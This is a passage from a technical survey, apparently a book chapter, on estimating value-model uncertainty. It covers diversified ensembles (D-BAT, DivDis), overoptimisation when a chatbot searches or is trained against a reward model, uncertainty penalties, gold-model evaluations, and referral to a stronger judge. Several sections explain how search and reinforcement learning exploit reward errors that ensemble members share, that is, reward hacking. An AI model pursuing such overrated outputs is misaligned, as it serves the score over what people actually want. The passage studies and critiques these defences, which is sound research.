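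Checking the members against new judgments from the same residents doesn't reveal the mistake either. The new judgments contain it too, so the measured error is close to zero. To find the mistake, someone would have to collect a different kind of judgment, perhaps from residents who had lived for a month with the people they were rating.

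## Can models be trained to disagree where the data leave the answer open?

Ensemble members often make the same guess because many rules fit the judgments and training leads every member to the same one. Using different pretraining seeds helps somewhat, but it leaves the differences between members to chance. Several researchers have instead trained members to disagree. Each member must fit the judged options as well as before, and is also rewarded for scoring a set of new, unjudged options differently from the others. Members can then disagree only where the judgments leave the answer open, because disagreeing elsewhere would make them fit the judgments worse. Engineers can use this disagreement to flag possible guesses or to choose which options to ask people about.

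### Pulling two value models apart

In the example with reported happiness, actual wellbeing and freedom, the weights $(t, 1-t, 1)$ fit the judgments for any $t$, but five independently trained members gave the ambiguous option (1,0,1) almost the same score. Suppose an engineer keeps one member with $t = ½$ and trains another to fit the same judgments while moving its score for (1,0,1) as far away as possible. Since $t$ doesn't affect the fit, it can take any value in the second member, such as $t = -1$.

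| Option | Member with weights (½, ½, 1) | Member with weights (−1, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0), judged | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0,1), judged | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1,1), new but determined | 2 | 2 |
| (1,0,1), new and open | 1.5 | 0 |

The members now differ on the open option and still agree on the determined one. The size of the gap means little, because the data allow $t$ to go to −10 or −1,000 and the gap depends on the limit the engineer sets.

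### Two training objectives

The two best-known methods were built for classifiers, whose predictions are probabilities and so can differ only by a limited amount. These methods can be applied to a reward model by treating "A is better" and "B is better" as the two classes.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the members one after another. Their method, D-BAT, works as follows:

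1. Train one model on the labelled data in the ordinary way.
2. Train another on the same data, with an added cost for agreeing with the existing model on unlabelled examples.
3. Repeat for further members, comparing each with all the earlier ones.

If the existing model gives a class the probability $p_1$ and the new model gives it $p_2$, the cost of agreement on one example is

$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big).$$

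Suppose the existing reward model is 90% sure that A is better. The new model's penalty is 1.71 if it is also 90% sure of A, 0.69 if undecided and 0.20 if 90% sure of B. A weight $\alpha$ sets how much this penalty counts against fitting the labels. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training all members at once, but this was unstable and tended to lose the simplest rule, which may be the right one.

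Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train several output heads on one shared network at the same time. Their method, DivDis, minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i R(f_i).$$

$\mathcal{L}(f_i)$ is head $i$'s error on the labelled data. $I(f_i, f_j)$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data. It measures how much knowing one head's prediction helps predict the other's, and is zero when the predictions are independent. $R(f_i)$ keeps the share of unlabelled examples that a head gives each label near an expected value, so that the head can't differ from the others just by giving every example the same label.

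Lee and colleagues chose independence over disagreement because a model that always gives the opposite answer to another relies on the same feature. Pagliardini and colleagues reply that mutual information is the wrong measure, because it assigns no diversity to two models that give opposite answers on every unlabelled example. Later tests showed that each side is right for some unlabelled data.

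### When two cues always coincide

Both groups tested their methods with training data in which a misleading cue and the intended one always occur together, as weather and tank type do in the tank story. One dataset pairs every handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car and every 1 with a photograph of a truck. In another, waterbirds always appear against water and land birds against land. Lee and colleagues also used a dataset of sentence pairs, altered so that every contradiction contains a word such as "no" or "never" and no other pair does. In the test data, the two cues no longer always occur together.

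| Task (method) | Chance | Ordinary training | Best diversified member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, by shape (D-BAT) | 10% | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Digit and clothing, by clothing (D-BAT) | 50% | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| Digit and vehicle, by vehicle (D-BAT) | 50% | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Birds, worst group (DivDis) | 50% | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| Sentence pairs, worst group (DivDis) | 33% | 22.8% | 71.5% |

The worst group is the combination of bird type and background with the lowest accuracy, such as waterbirds on land. Models trained in the ordinary way score far below chance on this group because the background is misleading.

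Picking the best member requires some labels from the new data, so a fair comparison lets an ordinary ensemble use them too. On the bird images, two independently trained models with the same selection step reached only 36.0%. Evidently neither had learned to rely on the bird, so no selection rule could have solved the problem.

The gains are less consistent on data that researchers did not construct to be ambiguous. D-BAT raised accuracy on tumour images from a new hospital from 80.3% to 93.1%, but on photographs of household objects only from 50.4% to 51.1%, which is within the noise. In chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in their chest, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain. On patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC only from 0.717 to 0.737.

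### Turning disagreement into questions

DivDis ranks the unlabelled examples by the total difference between the heads' predictions, $\sum_{i \neq j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|$. People label the few at the top, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of them right. On the digit and vehicle images, one label was enough to pick the better of two heads, whereas up to 32 labels were needed when the examples were chosen at random. On the bird images, DivDis with four labels beat two other methods that used 128.

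Lee and colleagues also derive how many randomly chosen labels are enough to pick the best of $N$ heads with probability $1-\delta$, when the best head's error rate is lower than the next one's by $\Delta$:

$$m = \frac{2\,\ln(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}.$$

With two heads, a gap of 0.3 and a 95% guarantee, the formula gives 98 labels. This number grows only with the logarithm of the number of heads, so a larger ensemble needs few extra labels. A smaller gap requires many more, and at 0.03 the formula gives almost 10,000. The formula also assumes that one of the heads is good.

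Stuart Armstrong and colleagues proposed a similar idea for value learning, called concept extrapolation. A system works out the different ways in which a concept it learned in one setting could extend to a new one, and then has to settle which extension people intend. They tested it in the video game CoinRun. In the training levels the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward, and ordinary agents often run past the coin when it is elsewhere. They reported that their agent did better than ordinary agents without any new reward information. However, CoinRun has two obvious candidate goals, while a plan for a town can raise many considerations that nobody has listed.

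### Disagreement as a flag

Choosing the best member tests whether an ensemble contains the right rule, but a flag has to rise on doubtful options and stay low on sound ones. Pagliardini and colleagues tested part of this with ensembles of four image classifiers trained on five classes of small photographs. They used their method, D-BAT, to train the members to disagree on photographs from five other classes, then tested them on pictures from a separate collection of 100 categories. An ordinary ensemble and test-time dropout often gave these pictures a confidence above 90%, while most of the D-BAT ensemble's confidences were below 70%. The D-BAT ensemble's accuracy on the familiar classes was 91.2%, against 92% for the ordinary ensemble.

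This improves on ordinary ensembles, but the test is easier than detecting when a value model is guessing. Almost none of the new pictures belonged to the five classes, so low confidence was the right response to nearly all of them. A value model can score some new options on good grounds, such as the park proposal written as a limerick, and a useful detector would have to avoid flagging those scores.

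In a smaller experiment, Pagliardini and colleagues trained pairs of networks to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, then tested them on distorted images far from either digit. Ordinary pairs showed almost no uncertainty on those images. D-BAT pairs showed more, but the amount varied a lot between training runs. The researchers explain that the training objective doesn't target those images, and that the two networks in a pair can differ in many ways.

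### The unlabelled examples decide what the members find

Unlabelled options are easy to collect because nobody has to judge them, but they have to include some on which the members could disagree. In the flat-hunting example, an engineer could gather thousands of unrated listings, but if they are all summer listings, training does not reward any member for treating heating differently from the others.

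The mix of examples matters even when they are the right kind. Lee and colleagues describe a classifier trained on images of cows on grass and camels on sand, which could learn to recognise either the animal or the background. The table compares these two rules on three sets of unlabelled images.

| Unlabelled images | Share on which the two rules agree | Mutual information | Method that favours this pair of rules |
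|---|---|---|---|
| All four combinations, equally often | 50% | 0 | DivDis |
| Only cows on sand and camels on grass | 0% | 0.69 (the maximum) | D-BAT |
| Only cows on grass and camels on sand | 100% | 0.69 (the maximum) | Neither |

With the balanced mix, D-BAT also penalises models for agreeing about cows on grass, although the training images already show the correct label for that case. With only the unusual combinations, DivDis penalises a pair of models in which one classifies by animal and the other by background, because they always give opposite answers.

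*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proved this pattern for a simple two-dimensional task and confirmed it on the digit and vehicle images. D-BAT did best when the misleading rule was wrong on every unlabelled image, and DivDis did best when the rule was right on half of them. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy on other mixes, and neither tuning the strength of the disagreement term nor adding ensemble members made up for the loss.

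An engineer can't easily choose the right method, because the choice depends on the share of unlabelled examples on which the misleading rule gives the right answer. Computing that share requires knowing both the rule and the right answers. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating it and blending the two objectives accordingly, but an estimate would need some labels from the new data.

The unlabelled examples also have to resemble the options the model will later score. Pagliardini and colleagues replaced the cars and trucks in their unlabelled images with other subjects, such as frogs and cats, while still testing on cars and trucks. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.0%, not far above chance. The same kind of change lowered accuracy by only about 6 points with clothing and by almost nothing with coloured digits, so the loss seems to be largest when the intended cue is hard to learn.

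### Cues that the models don't pick up

Ensemble members can disagree only about features they represent. Lee and colleagues built images from four tiles (a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph), each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. They trained four heads and checked, for each tile, whether any head had learned to use it.

| Cue | Best of four DivDis heads | A model trained on that cue directly |
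|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Photograph | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the heads barely learned to use the photograph. If the photograph were the cue people cared about, the four heads could disagree strongly and all be wrong about it.

The choice of network affects which cues the members find. Benoit and colleagues compared combinations of architecture and pretraining, and the best beat the next best by 10 to 20 percentage points. No combination was best on both datasets, and accuracy on a standard image benchmark didn't predict which would do well. They also tested two sets of unlabelled images with the same training data. With one set, a simple network reached 89.2% accuracy and a ResNet, a standard image network, reached 56.7%. With the other, the simple network reached 55.4% and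 the ResNet 77.0%.

Pagliardini and colleagues point out that if a pretrained network has discarded a feature, no head on top of it can recover that feature, however strongly training pushes the heads to disagree. This matters for reward models because ensembles that save compute put small heads on one frozen language model.

### Disagreeing about everything

Too much pressure to disagree can make models disagree even where the data settle the answer. A flexible model can satisfy the objective by learning to tell labelled examples from unlabelled ones, then answering correctly on the labelled ones and differently on the rest. Suppose the town's rated proposals all used an old form and the unrated ones use a new form. An ensemble member could use the form's layout to reverse its rating of every new proposal without learning anything about parks. The ensemble would then flag every new proposal,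 including the ordinary plan for benches and a path.

Pagliardini and colleagues list this shortcut as a limitation and found that larger networks need a weaker push. The best value of $\alpha$ ranged from 1 for some tasks down to 0.000001 for the tumour images. When the unlabelled examples are close to the training data, a strong push can also force a new member into errors just to differ from an earlier member that was right. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore strongly affects the number of flags, and tuning it requires labelled examples of the new kind or some substitute for them.

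Diversity alone also doesn't make it likely that any member is right. Benoit and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no questions. For example, suppose there are four new options and people would accept all of them. One member rejects all four, and six others each accept a different pair. Any two members agree on at most two options, so the ensemble is very diverse, yet no member gets more than half right. The members also split 3 to 4 on every option, so their disagreement can't show which option is the most doubtful.

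The number of possible answer patterns doubles with each new option and exceeds $10^{30}$ for 100 options, so a few members can't cover them all. The methods work when training favours simple rules and the intended rule is among the simplest few. In Benoit and colleagues' tests, going from two members to five didn't meaningfully improve results, and DivDis got worse with many more heads. The objection that a cautious learner asks about wind before it asks about brains applies here too, since members can differ over any feature the judgments never tested.

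### Versions for reward models

The methods built for reward models create diversity or uncertainty less directly. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) trains an ensemble of low-rank adapters on one language model. Random starting weights alone gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates, which the paper attributes to a lack of diversity. It therefore adds a term that favours a high nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. This norm is larger when the rows point in different directions. For example, it is 1.41 for two identical rows (1,0) and (1,0), and 2 for the perpendicular rows (1,0) and (0,1). Another norm in the formula keeps the weights from simply growing.

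The adapter method makes the members' weights differ, whereas D-BAT and DivDis make their predictions differ on new examples. Pagliardini and colleagues criticise an older method based on weights because two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function from the same misleading cue. The adapter method needs no unlabelled options, but the engineer cannot direct the diversity towards the options that people will face.

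Adv-RM, a method from 2025, trains a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly and other reward models don't, then adds those answers to the first model's training data as bad examples. This finds weaknesses that a fixed set of examples would miss. But it can't find an error that all the reward models share, and unless people check the answers, it may teach the first model to reject good answers that are merely unusual.

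Segonne and colleagues create artificial unfamiliar inputs, called pseudo-inputs, by shifting training inputs step by step to where the estimated data density is low. At these pseudo-inputs, they train the model's variance output towards a high level chosen in advance. They train the mean prediction beforehand, so this step doesn't change it. Pseudo-inputs close to the training data were enough to keep uncertainty high further out.

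They tested this on regression problems and image generators, not on reward models. With the added caution, the method assigned the highest likelihood to the test data on only 2 of 24 regression datasets, compared with 5 for the same model without pseudo-inputs. The result also depends on the density estimate, so an option that looks familiar, like the recording benches, would probably get no extra uncertainty.

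Engineers also have to decide how to turn disagreement into a lower score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a theoretical preprint, derive the cautious score

$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big],$$

where the average runs over the possible rewards $r$ and a smaller $\tau$ means more caution. If the rewards follow a bell curve, this equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$. An ensemble trained to disagree is more likely to split into camps. Suppose eight members score an answer 3 and two score it −3. With $\tau = 0.5$, the exact formula gives −2.2, but the bell-curve version gives −4.6, lower than any member's score.

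Hahami and colleagues stress that such a penalty is only as informative as the distribution of rewards behind it. When engineers train members to disagree, that distribution depends partly on their choice of $\alpha$ and unlabelled examples. If two of ten members disagree with the rest, that doesn't mean the answer has a 20% chance of being bad.

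## Do the warnings survive a search for high-scoring options?

A system that uses a value model usually generates many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, or trains a chatbot for thousands of steps towards higher scores. Both are searches for high-scoring options, and a warning that works well on a random sample of options can fail on the ones a search finds.

### The winner's overestimate

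Suppose a town has a set of park proposals, and residents would rate every one 0. A value model scores each proposal with a random error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model is unbiased, and any given proposal is as likely to score too high as too low. But the highest-scoring proposal is the one with the largest positive error, which tends to grow with the number of proposals.

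In the last two columns of the table, the only change is that the proposals differ in true quality, with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the errors.

| Proposals scored | Winner's score, all equally good | Winner's score, quality varies | Winner's true quality, quality varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

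When quality varies, half of the winner's score is error and half reflects real quality. The score therefore overstates how good the winner is, but searching through more proposals still finds better ones. Afrin and Shihab's bound covers errors of this kind.

The search does harm when a few options have much larger errors than the rest. Suppose 1 proposal in 100 has a true quality of −1 but also has a feature that makes the value model score it above all the ordinary proposals. The search picks such a proposal whenever one is among the candidates. Now suppose a detector discards 90% of these proposals and raises no false alarms.

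| Proposals scored | Winner's average true quality, no detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

As a search considers more proposals, the winner's quality rises at first and then falls, while its score keeps rising. This pattern is called overoptimisation. If 1 in 100 proposals is overrated, a detector that catches 90% of them leaves 1 in 1,000, so the same fall in quality happens after a search ten times as long. The detector therefore helps a lot in a search of 100 proposals but not in one of 10,000. Catching 99% would delay the fall by a factor of 100.

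### Overrated and unflagged

A penalty for uncertainty works in much the same way. The penalised score of an option is $q + e - \beta u$, where $q$ is its true quality, $e$ the error of the mean score, $u$ the estimated uncertainty and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Searching for the highest penalised score favours options with large positive errors and small uncertainties. Errors shared by all the ensemble members can be large while $u$ stays small, because the members still agree.

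Suppose the value model overrates 1 answer in 100 by 4 points. The ensemble members' scores have a standard deviation of 2 on nine tenths of these answers and only 0.2 on the rest. With a penalty of $\beta = 2$ standard deviations, the first group loses 4 points, which cancels the overestimate. The second group loses 0.4 points and is still overrated by 3.6.

Reinforcement learning can make that second kind common. Training usually includes a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's distribution of answers has moved from the original one. If $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty, the chatbot that maximizes reward minus the penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If $\tau = 0.5$ and all other answers have a reward of 0,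 the odds of the overrated, unflagged answers grow by a factor of $e^{7.2}$, about 1,340, which takes them from 1 in 1,000 answers to 57%. With $\tau = 1$ they reach 3.5%.

Methods that penalise uncertainty rely on the assumption that the expected size of the reward's error is at most some increasing function of the uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states this assumption explicitly, and its method reduced the exploitation of faulty rewards by up to 93.6% in simple simulated environments. The assumption fails when the models in an ensemble share an error, because they can agree on a wrong score. A search for high-scoring options can exploit even a few such cases.

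### What to do with a flag

A developer who has an uncertainty estimate can use it in several ways, and each has a price.

- **Subtract a penalty.** This requires running the whole ensemble, or some substitute for it, on every candidate. Someone also has to choose the size of the penalty, and good options that are merely unusual lose points.
- **Take the lowest member's score.** There is no penalty to choose, but one badly trained member can sink a good option.
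- **Discard flagged options.** The search loses the good ones along with the bad, and if the detector flags every candidate there is nothing left to choose from.
- **Send flagged options to a person or a stronger model.** This costs time and money, and it helps only if the person or model knows better.

The first two rules can lead to different choices. In the earlier five-member example, option A had scores close to 2.0, and option B had scores of 4, 1, 5, −1 and 3.5, which average 2.5. The second rule compares the lowest scores, 1.9 for A and −1 for B, so it easily picks A. The first rule subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance from the average, so its choice depends on $\lambda$. B's variance is 4.8 (dividing the squared deviations by 5). With $\lambda = 0.5$, B's score drops to 0.10 and A wins, but with $\lambda = 0.1$, B's score is 2.02 and it narrowly beats A.

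Hahami and colleagues show that these rules are versions of a single one, their cautious score $-\tau \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\tau}]$. One way to read the formula is to imagine an opponent who may shift weight towards the ensemble members with the lowest scores, but who pays $\tau$ for each unit of KL divergence from equal weights. If shifting weight is very expensive, the opponent leaves the weights alone, and the result is the plain mean. If it is free, the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest member. The variance penalty, with $\lambda = 1/(2\tau)$, lies in between. For option B:

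| Price $\tau$ | Cautious score | Mean minus variance$/(2\tau)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.26 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −21.50 |

Although the variance version can fall below every member's score, Hahami and colleagues recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because a few members give little information about the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$ with $K$ members, which is 71% for five members and 20% for 51.

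A natural choice in this framework is to use the same $\tau$ for caution and for the KL penalty, which would leave one less number to tune. Hahami and colleagues do this for simplicity but note that the two values can differ. Their paper explains what each rule assumes, but it is theoretical and includes no experiments, so it doesn't show which rule works best.

### Ensembles against a "gold" judge

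Measuring overoptimisation properly would require people to judge thousands of answers at every stage of the search, so researchers usually replace the people with a larger reward model, called the gold model, and treat its scores as the truth. They train smaller reward models on preferences generated by the gold model, optimise answers against the small models, and track how the gold score changes.

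Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used this design to test ensembles. The gold model had 7 billion weights, and the small reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. A chatbot wrote two answers to each of about 46,000 instructions, and the answer with the higher gold-model score was labeled better. In one version of the data, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of these labels at random to imitate disagreement among people. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same labels. They differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data.

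With best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Either taking the lowest score or penalising the variance prevented overoptimisation. Taking the plain mean also prevented it with clean labels, but with noisy labels the gold score eventually fell.

Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Both cautious rules reduced it, but they needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which also limited the improvement in quality. The variance penalty worked partly by keeping the chatbot to answers on which the ensemble members agreed. During training on noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the chatbot optimised the plain mean, but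 only by about 20% with the variance penalty. As Coste and colleagues point out, taking the lowest score protects against overestimates only if at least one member doesn't overestimate.

These results look better for penalties than those of Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that subtracting the standard deviation did no better than averaging. The setups differ in many ways, but one possible reason is that Coste and colleagues added noise that favoured nothing in particular, while real people's preferences lean towards particular things, such as longer summaries.

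Scoring answers with five reward models takes several times as much computation as scoring with one. The largest best-of-N test took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor, though most of that was presumably spent generating the answers. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a design needing less computation, with three linear heads on one shared model, performed as well as a full ensemble of three. The proxy reward model had 1.3 billion weights.

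### Staying where the judgments are

A KL penalty holds the chatbot near its original behaviour, which isn't necessarily where the reward model is reliable. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tried to hold it near the reward model's training data instead:

1. They gave the reward model a second output that predicts the next token, and trained it on the answers in the preference data.
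2. At each point in an answer, a token counts as supported if this output gives it a probability above zero. (A language model gives every token some probability, so applying the rule takes a cut-off.)
3. During reinforcement learning, an unsupported token gets the lowest value that any continuation could have. Supported tokens keep their ordinary value.

An ensemble penalty also lowers the scores of familiar answers on which the members disagree, which the support rule does not change. Dai and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, training with the support rule converges to the best chatbot that uses only supported tokens.

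They also checked whether support identifies unreliable scores. They collected answers written during training and paired each with the original chatbot's answer to the same prompt. Judged by the gold model, the small reward model picked the better answer 75.91% of the time when the new answer had only supported tokens and 58.10% of the time when it had at least one unsupported token. Since 58.10% is close to the 50% expected by chance, an unsupported token is a useful flag, but avoiding every unsupported answer also means giving up the good ones among them.

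The main experiment used a gold model with 8 billion weights and small reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion. The support method reached the highest gold score at all three sizes. Four-member ensembles still allowed overoptimisation, whether they used the variance penalty or the lowest score. Dai and colleagues attribute this to members overrating the same unfamiliar answers.

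Because the method judges familiarity word by word, it can miss an unfamiliar idea expressed in familiar words, as other detectors can. A proposal for benches that record nearby conversations uses ordinary words in an ordinary order, so each word could pass as supported. Dai and colleagues also point out that if the prompt is of a new kind, the reward model may not be able to score any answer to it reliably.

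### Why a gold model can flatter a method

The gold model is a learned value model, and its scores for answers unlike its own training data are guesses too. If a search finds answers that both the small models and the gold model overrate, the experiment records an improvement.

The small models are more likely to share the gold model's errors than an unrelated model would be, because they learned from its labels. Suppose answers vary in true quality with a variance of 1. The gold model adds an error with a variance of 0.5, and the small model copies that error and adds its own, also with a variance of 0.5. The best of 12,500 answers then scores about 5.5 on the small model, of which 2.8 is true quality, 1.4 is the gold model's error and 1.4 is the small model's own error. Measured with the gold model, the gain is 4.1, about 50% more than the true gain of 2.8. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating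 Reward Overoptimisation*, the two models were also different sizes of OPT, which could give them further errors in common.

Using a gold model also removes some of the hardest cases, the mistaken judgments that people share, because whatever the gold model prefers is correct by definition. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random doesn't reproduce these shared mistakes, since random errors cancel out over enough data and a common bias doesn't. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that model judges are more consistent than people and call for tests in more realistic settings.

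The size of the reported gains is also hard to interpret. A 30% improvement in a score with an arbitrary zero point doesn't translate directly into how much better people would find the answers. Comparisons between methods are more informative, provided the gold model's errors don't favour one of them.

### A test with right and wrong answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* needs no gold model because it uses questions with known answers. Its method, called caution, applies the student-and-teacher test from earlier and subtracts a multiple of the student's error from each candidate's score. The teacher's output is one of the reward model's hidden states. The student is a small network trained on answers to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. One chatbot with 3 billion weights wrote both these answers and the candidates.

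Each cell in the table shows the highest accuracy of best-of-N selection at any number of candidates, followed by its accuracy with 512 candidates. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard contains tasks from outside mathematics.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Reward model minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
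| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On familiar problems, combining the reward model with the penalty worked best, and accuracy fell little as the number of candidates grew. On the other two sets, the penalty worked better alone. Selecting by the penalty alone means choosing the candidate most typical of the answers the small network trained on, regardless of quality. On BigBench-Hard with 512 candidates, this was 13 times as accurate as selecting by the reward model, whose top-scoring candidates were almost always wrong.

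Versions of the small network that reproduced the hidden state more accurately led to worse selections, apparently because they also learned to reproduce it for unfamiliar answers. Final accuracy was 78.4% to 80.2% with these versions and 81.3% to 82.2% with simpler ones. The usual version of this technique, predicting the output of a random network, reached at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for predicting the reward model's own features.

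This is good evidence that a flag can survive a search through hundreds of candidates, though the largest search covered 512 and the task was favourable. When a chatbot solves most problems correctly, a typical answer is probably right. For the January flat, the typical recommendation might ignore heating, and a penalty for unusual answers would then favour it. Afrin and Shihab's test, also on school mathematics, found no clear benefit from penalising ensemble disagreement, so the choice of uncertainty signal may matter more than the decision to penalise it.

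### Can caution make things worse?

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping a chatbot close to familiar behaviour during one stage of training can make a later stage riskier. The researchers first trained a chatbot with 14 billion weights by direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They trained versions with $\beta$, the setting that controls how strongly the method holds the chatbot to a reference model, at 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each version against the mean score of three reward models with 1.7 billion weights, and measured the true result as accuracy on GSM8K.

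Sahoo and colleagues measure damage by adding up how far the reward models' score ran ahead of accuracy, with each taken relative to its starting value. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, and the most conservative start did worst. They explain that conservative training narrows the range of the chatbot's answers, which moves them away from the reward models' data and into regions where the models disagree.

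The evidence for this explanation is weak:

- The variety of the chatbot's output before further training, measured as entropy, was almost the same at all three settings, between 0.81 and 0.82.
- The answers of the most conservative version were closer to the reward models' training data than the others, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires.
- The paper's theory contradicts itself. One proposition states that entropy can't rise with $\beta$, and the proof in the appendix concludes that it can't fall.
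- The second stage also used a KL penalty that grows with $\beta$, so the versions differed in more than their starting point.

The damage measure has problems too. The gap between relative score and relative accuracy was mostly negative, so accuracy had improved more than the reward models' score. In the least conservative run, the gap reached about −3 million. This could happen if the chatbot got no question right in the first batch, because the formula divides by the starting accuracy plus a tiny constant. The measure then ignores negative gaps, so erratic values can distort it. The paper's perfect rank correlation rests on three points, which would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six.

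Sahoo and colleagues tested only small reward models from one family on one task, and they call for replication with more settings, models and tasks. Disagreement between the three reward models rose with conservatism, from 1.80 to 2.09, but the paper computed it from raw scores, so part of the disagreement may come from each model's arbitrary zero point. The paper gives a reason to measure the effect of conservative training instead of assuming it is safe, but it doesn't establish that such training usually backfires.

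### Asking a stronger model

A search doesn't have to discard uncertain options if a stronger model can judge them. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. The reward model compares two answers directly, which avoids arbitrary zero points. It estimates its epistemic uncertainty from how far a pair lies from its 6,766 training pairs, and it sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1 when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues ignore aleatoric uncertainty because a better judge can't resolve disagreements between people.

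The baseline sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. RM-Bench, one of the two test sets, contains 11,943 comparisons designed to separate content from style.

| Share of RM-Bench pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
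| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending 44.1% of the pairs to the judge achieved 69% of the available gain when the pairs were chosen by uncertainty, compared with 45% when they were chosen at random. The uncertainty flag was therefore informative, but the reward model also kept many wrong verdicts in which it was confident. On the safety questions of RewardBench, the other test set, choosing by uncertainty did worse than choosing at random, with 90.0% accuracy against 91.6% when 42.5% of all the pairs were sent.

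DeepSeek-R1 took 5,642 seconds to judge every RM-Bench pair, compared with 518 for the reward model alone, and it took longer on pairs with high uncertainty than on random ones. Xu and colleagues also used the two models together to train a chatbot, then measured its win rate on difficult prompts with a strong model as judge. The win rate was 29.8% when the most uncertain 18.3% of comparisons went to DeepSeek-R1, 28.5% when a similar number were referred at random, and 28.1% with the reward model alone. These differences are small, and two of the three runs with random referrals did worse than the run with none, which suggests that chance can shift the win rate by a point or two.

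The combination treats the judge's verdict as close to certain. If the judge picks one answer, training uses a probability near 1 that this answer is better, which corresponds to a large difference in reward (4.6 points for a probability of 0.99). The pairs on which the reward model is least reliable can therefore influence the chatbot most, and a mistaken verdict has as much weight as a correct one.

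### When nobody has judged anything like it

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy is known only for pairs with a known better answer. When no person has judged a given kind of option, its verdict is a prediction of what people would think, based on its training text. That prediction may still be better than the reward model's. DeepSeek-R1 was trained on text about surveillance, so it would probably detect that the benches record conversations, but that text doesn't establish how much this town's residents would mind.

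Asking a person produces new evidence, and one answer can also settle the value of other options. In the example with reported happiness, actual wellbeing and freedom, one judgment of the option (1,0,1) fixed all the weights, which determined the value of every other option. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain cases to people and adding their judgments to the training data. The number of cases is an obstacle. The training run with the most referrals by uncertainty called the judge 21,363 times, which would take a person 356 hours at one minute per case.

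A person's first verdict on something new can also be wrong. A resident who skims the proposal may miss the word "record", and one who notices it may not know how it feels to sit on such a bench. A flag would be more useful if it came with the feature that triggered it, so that the resident could consider it. An ensemble's standard deviation measures only how much its members disagree, but comparing what they respond to might show why. If living with an option would change people's minds, the town could try it before asking them, for example by installing one recording bench for a month, provided the trial does no lasting harm.

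## Can the uncertainty estimates themselves be checked on options nobody has judged?

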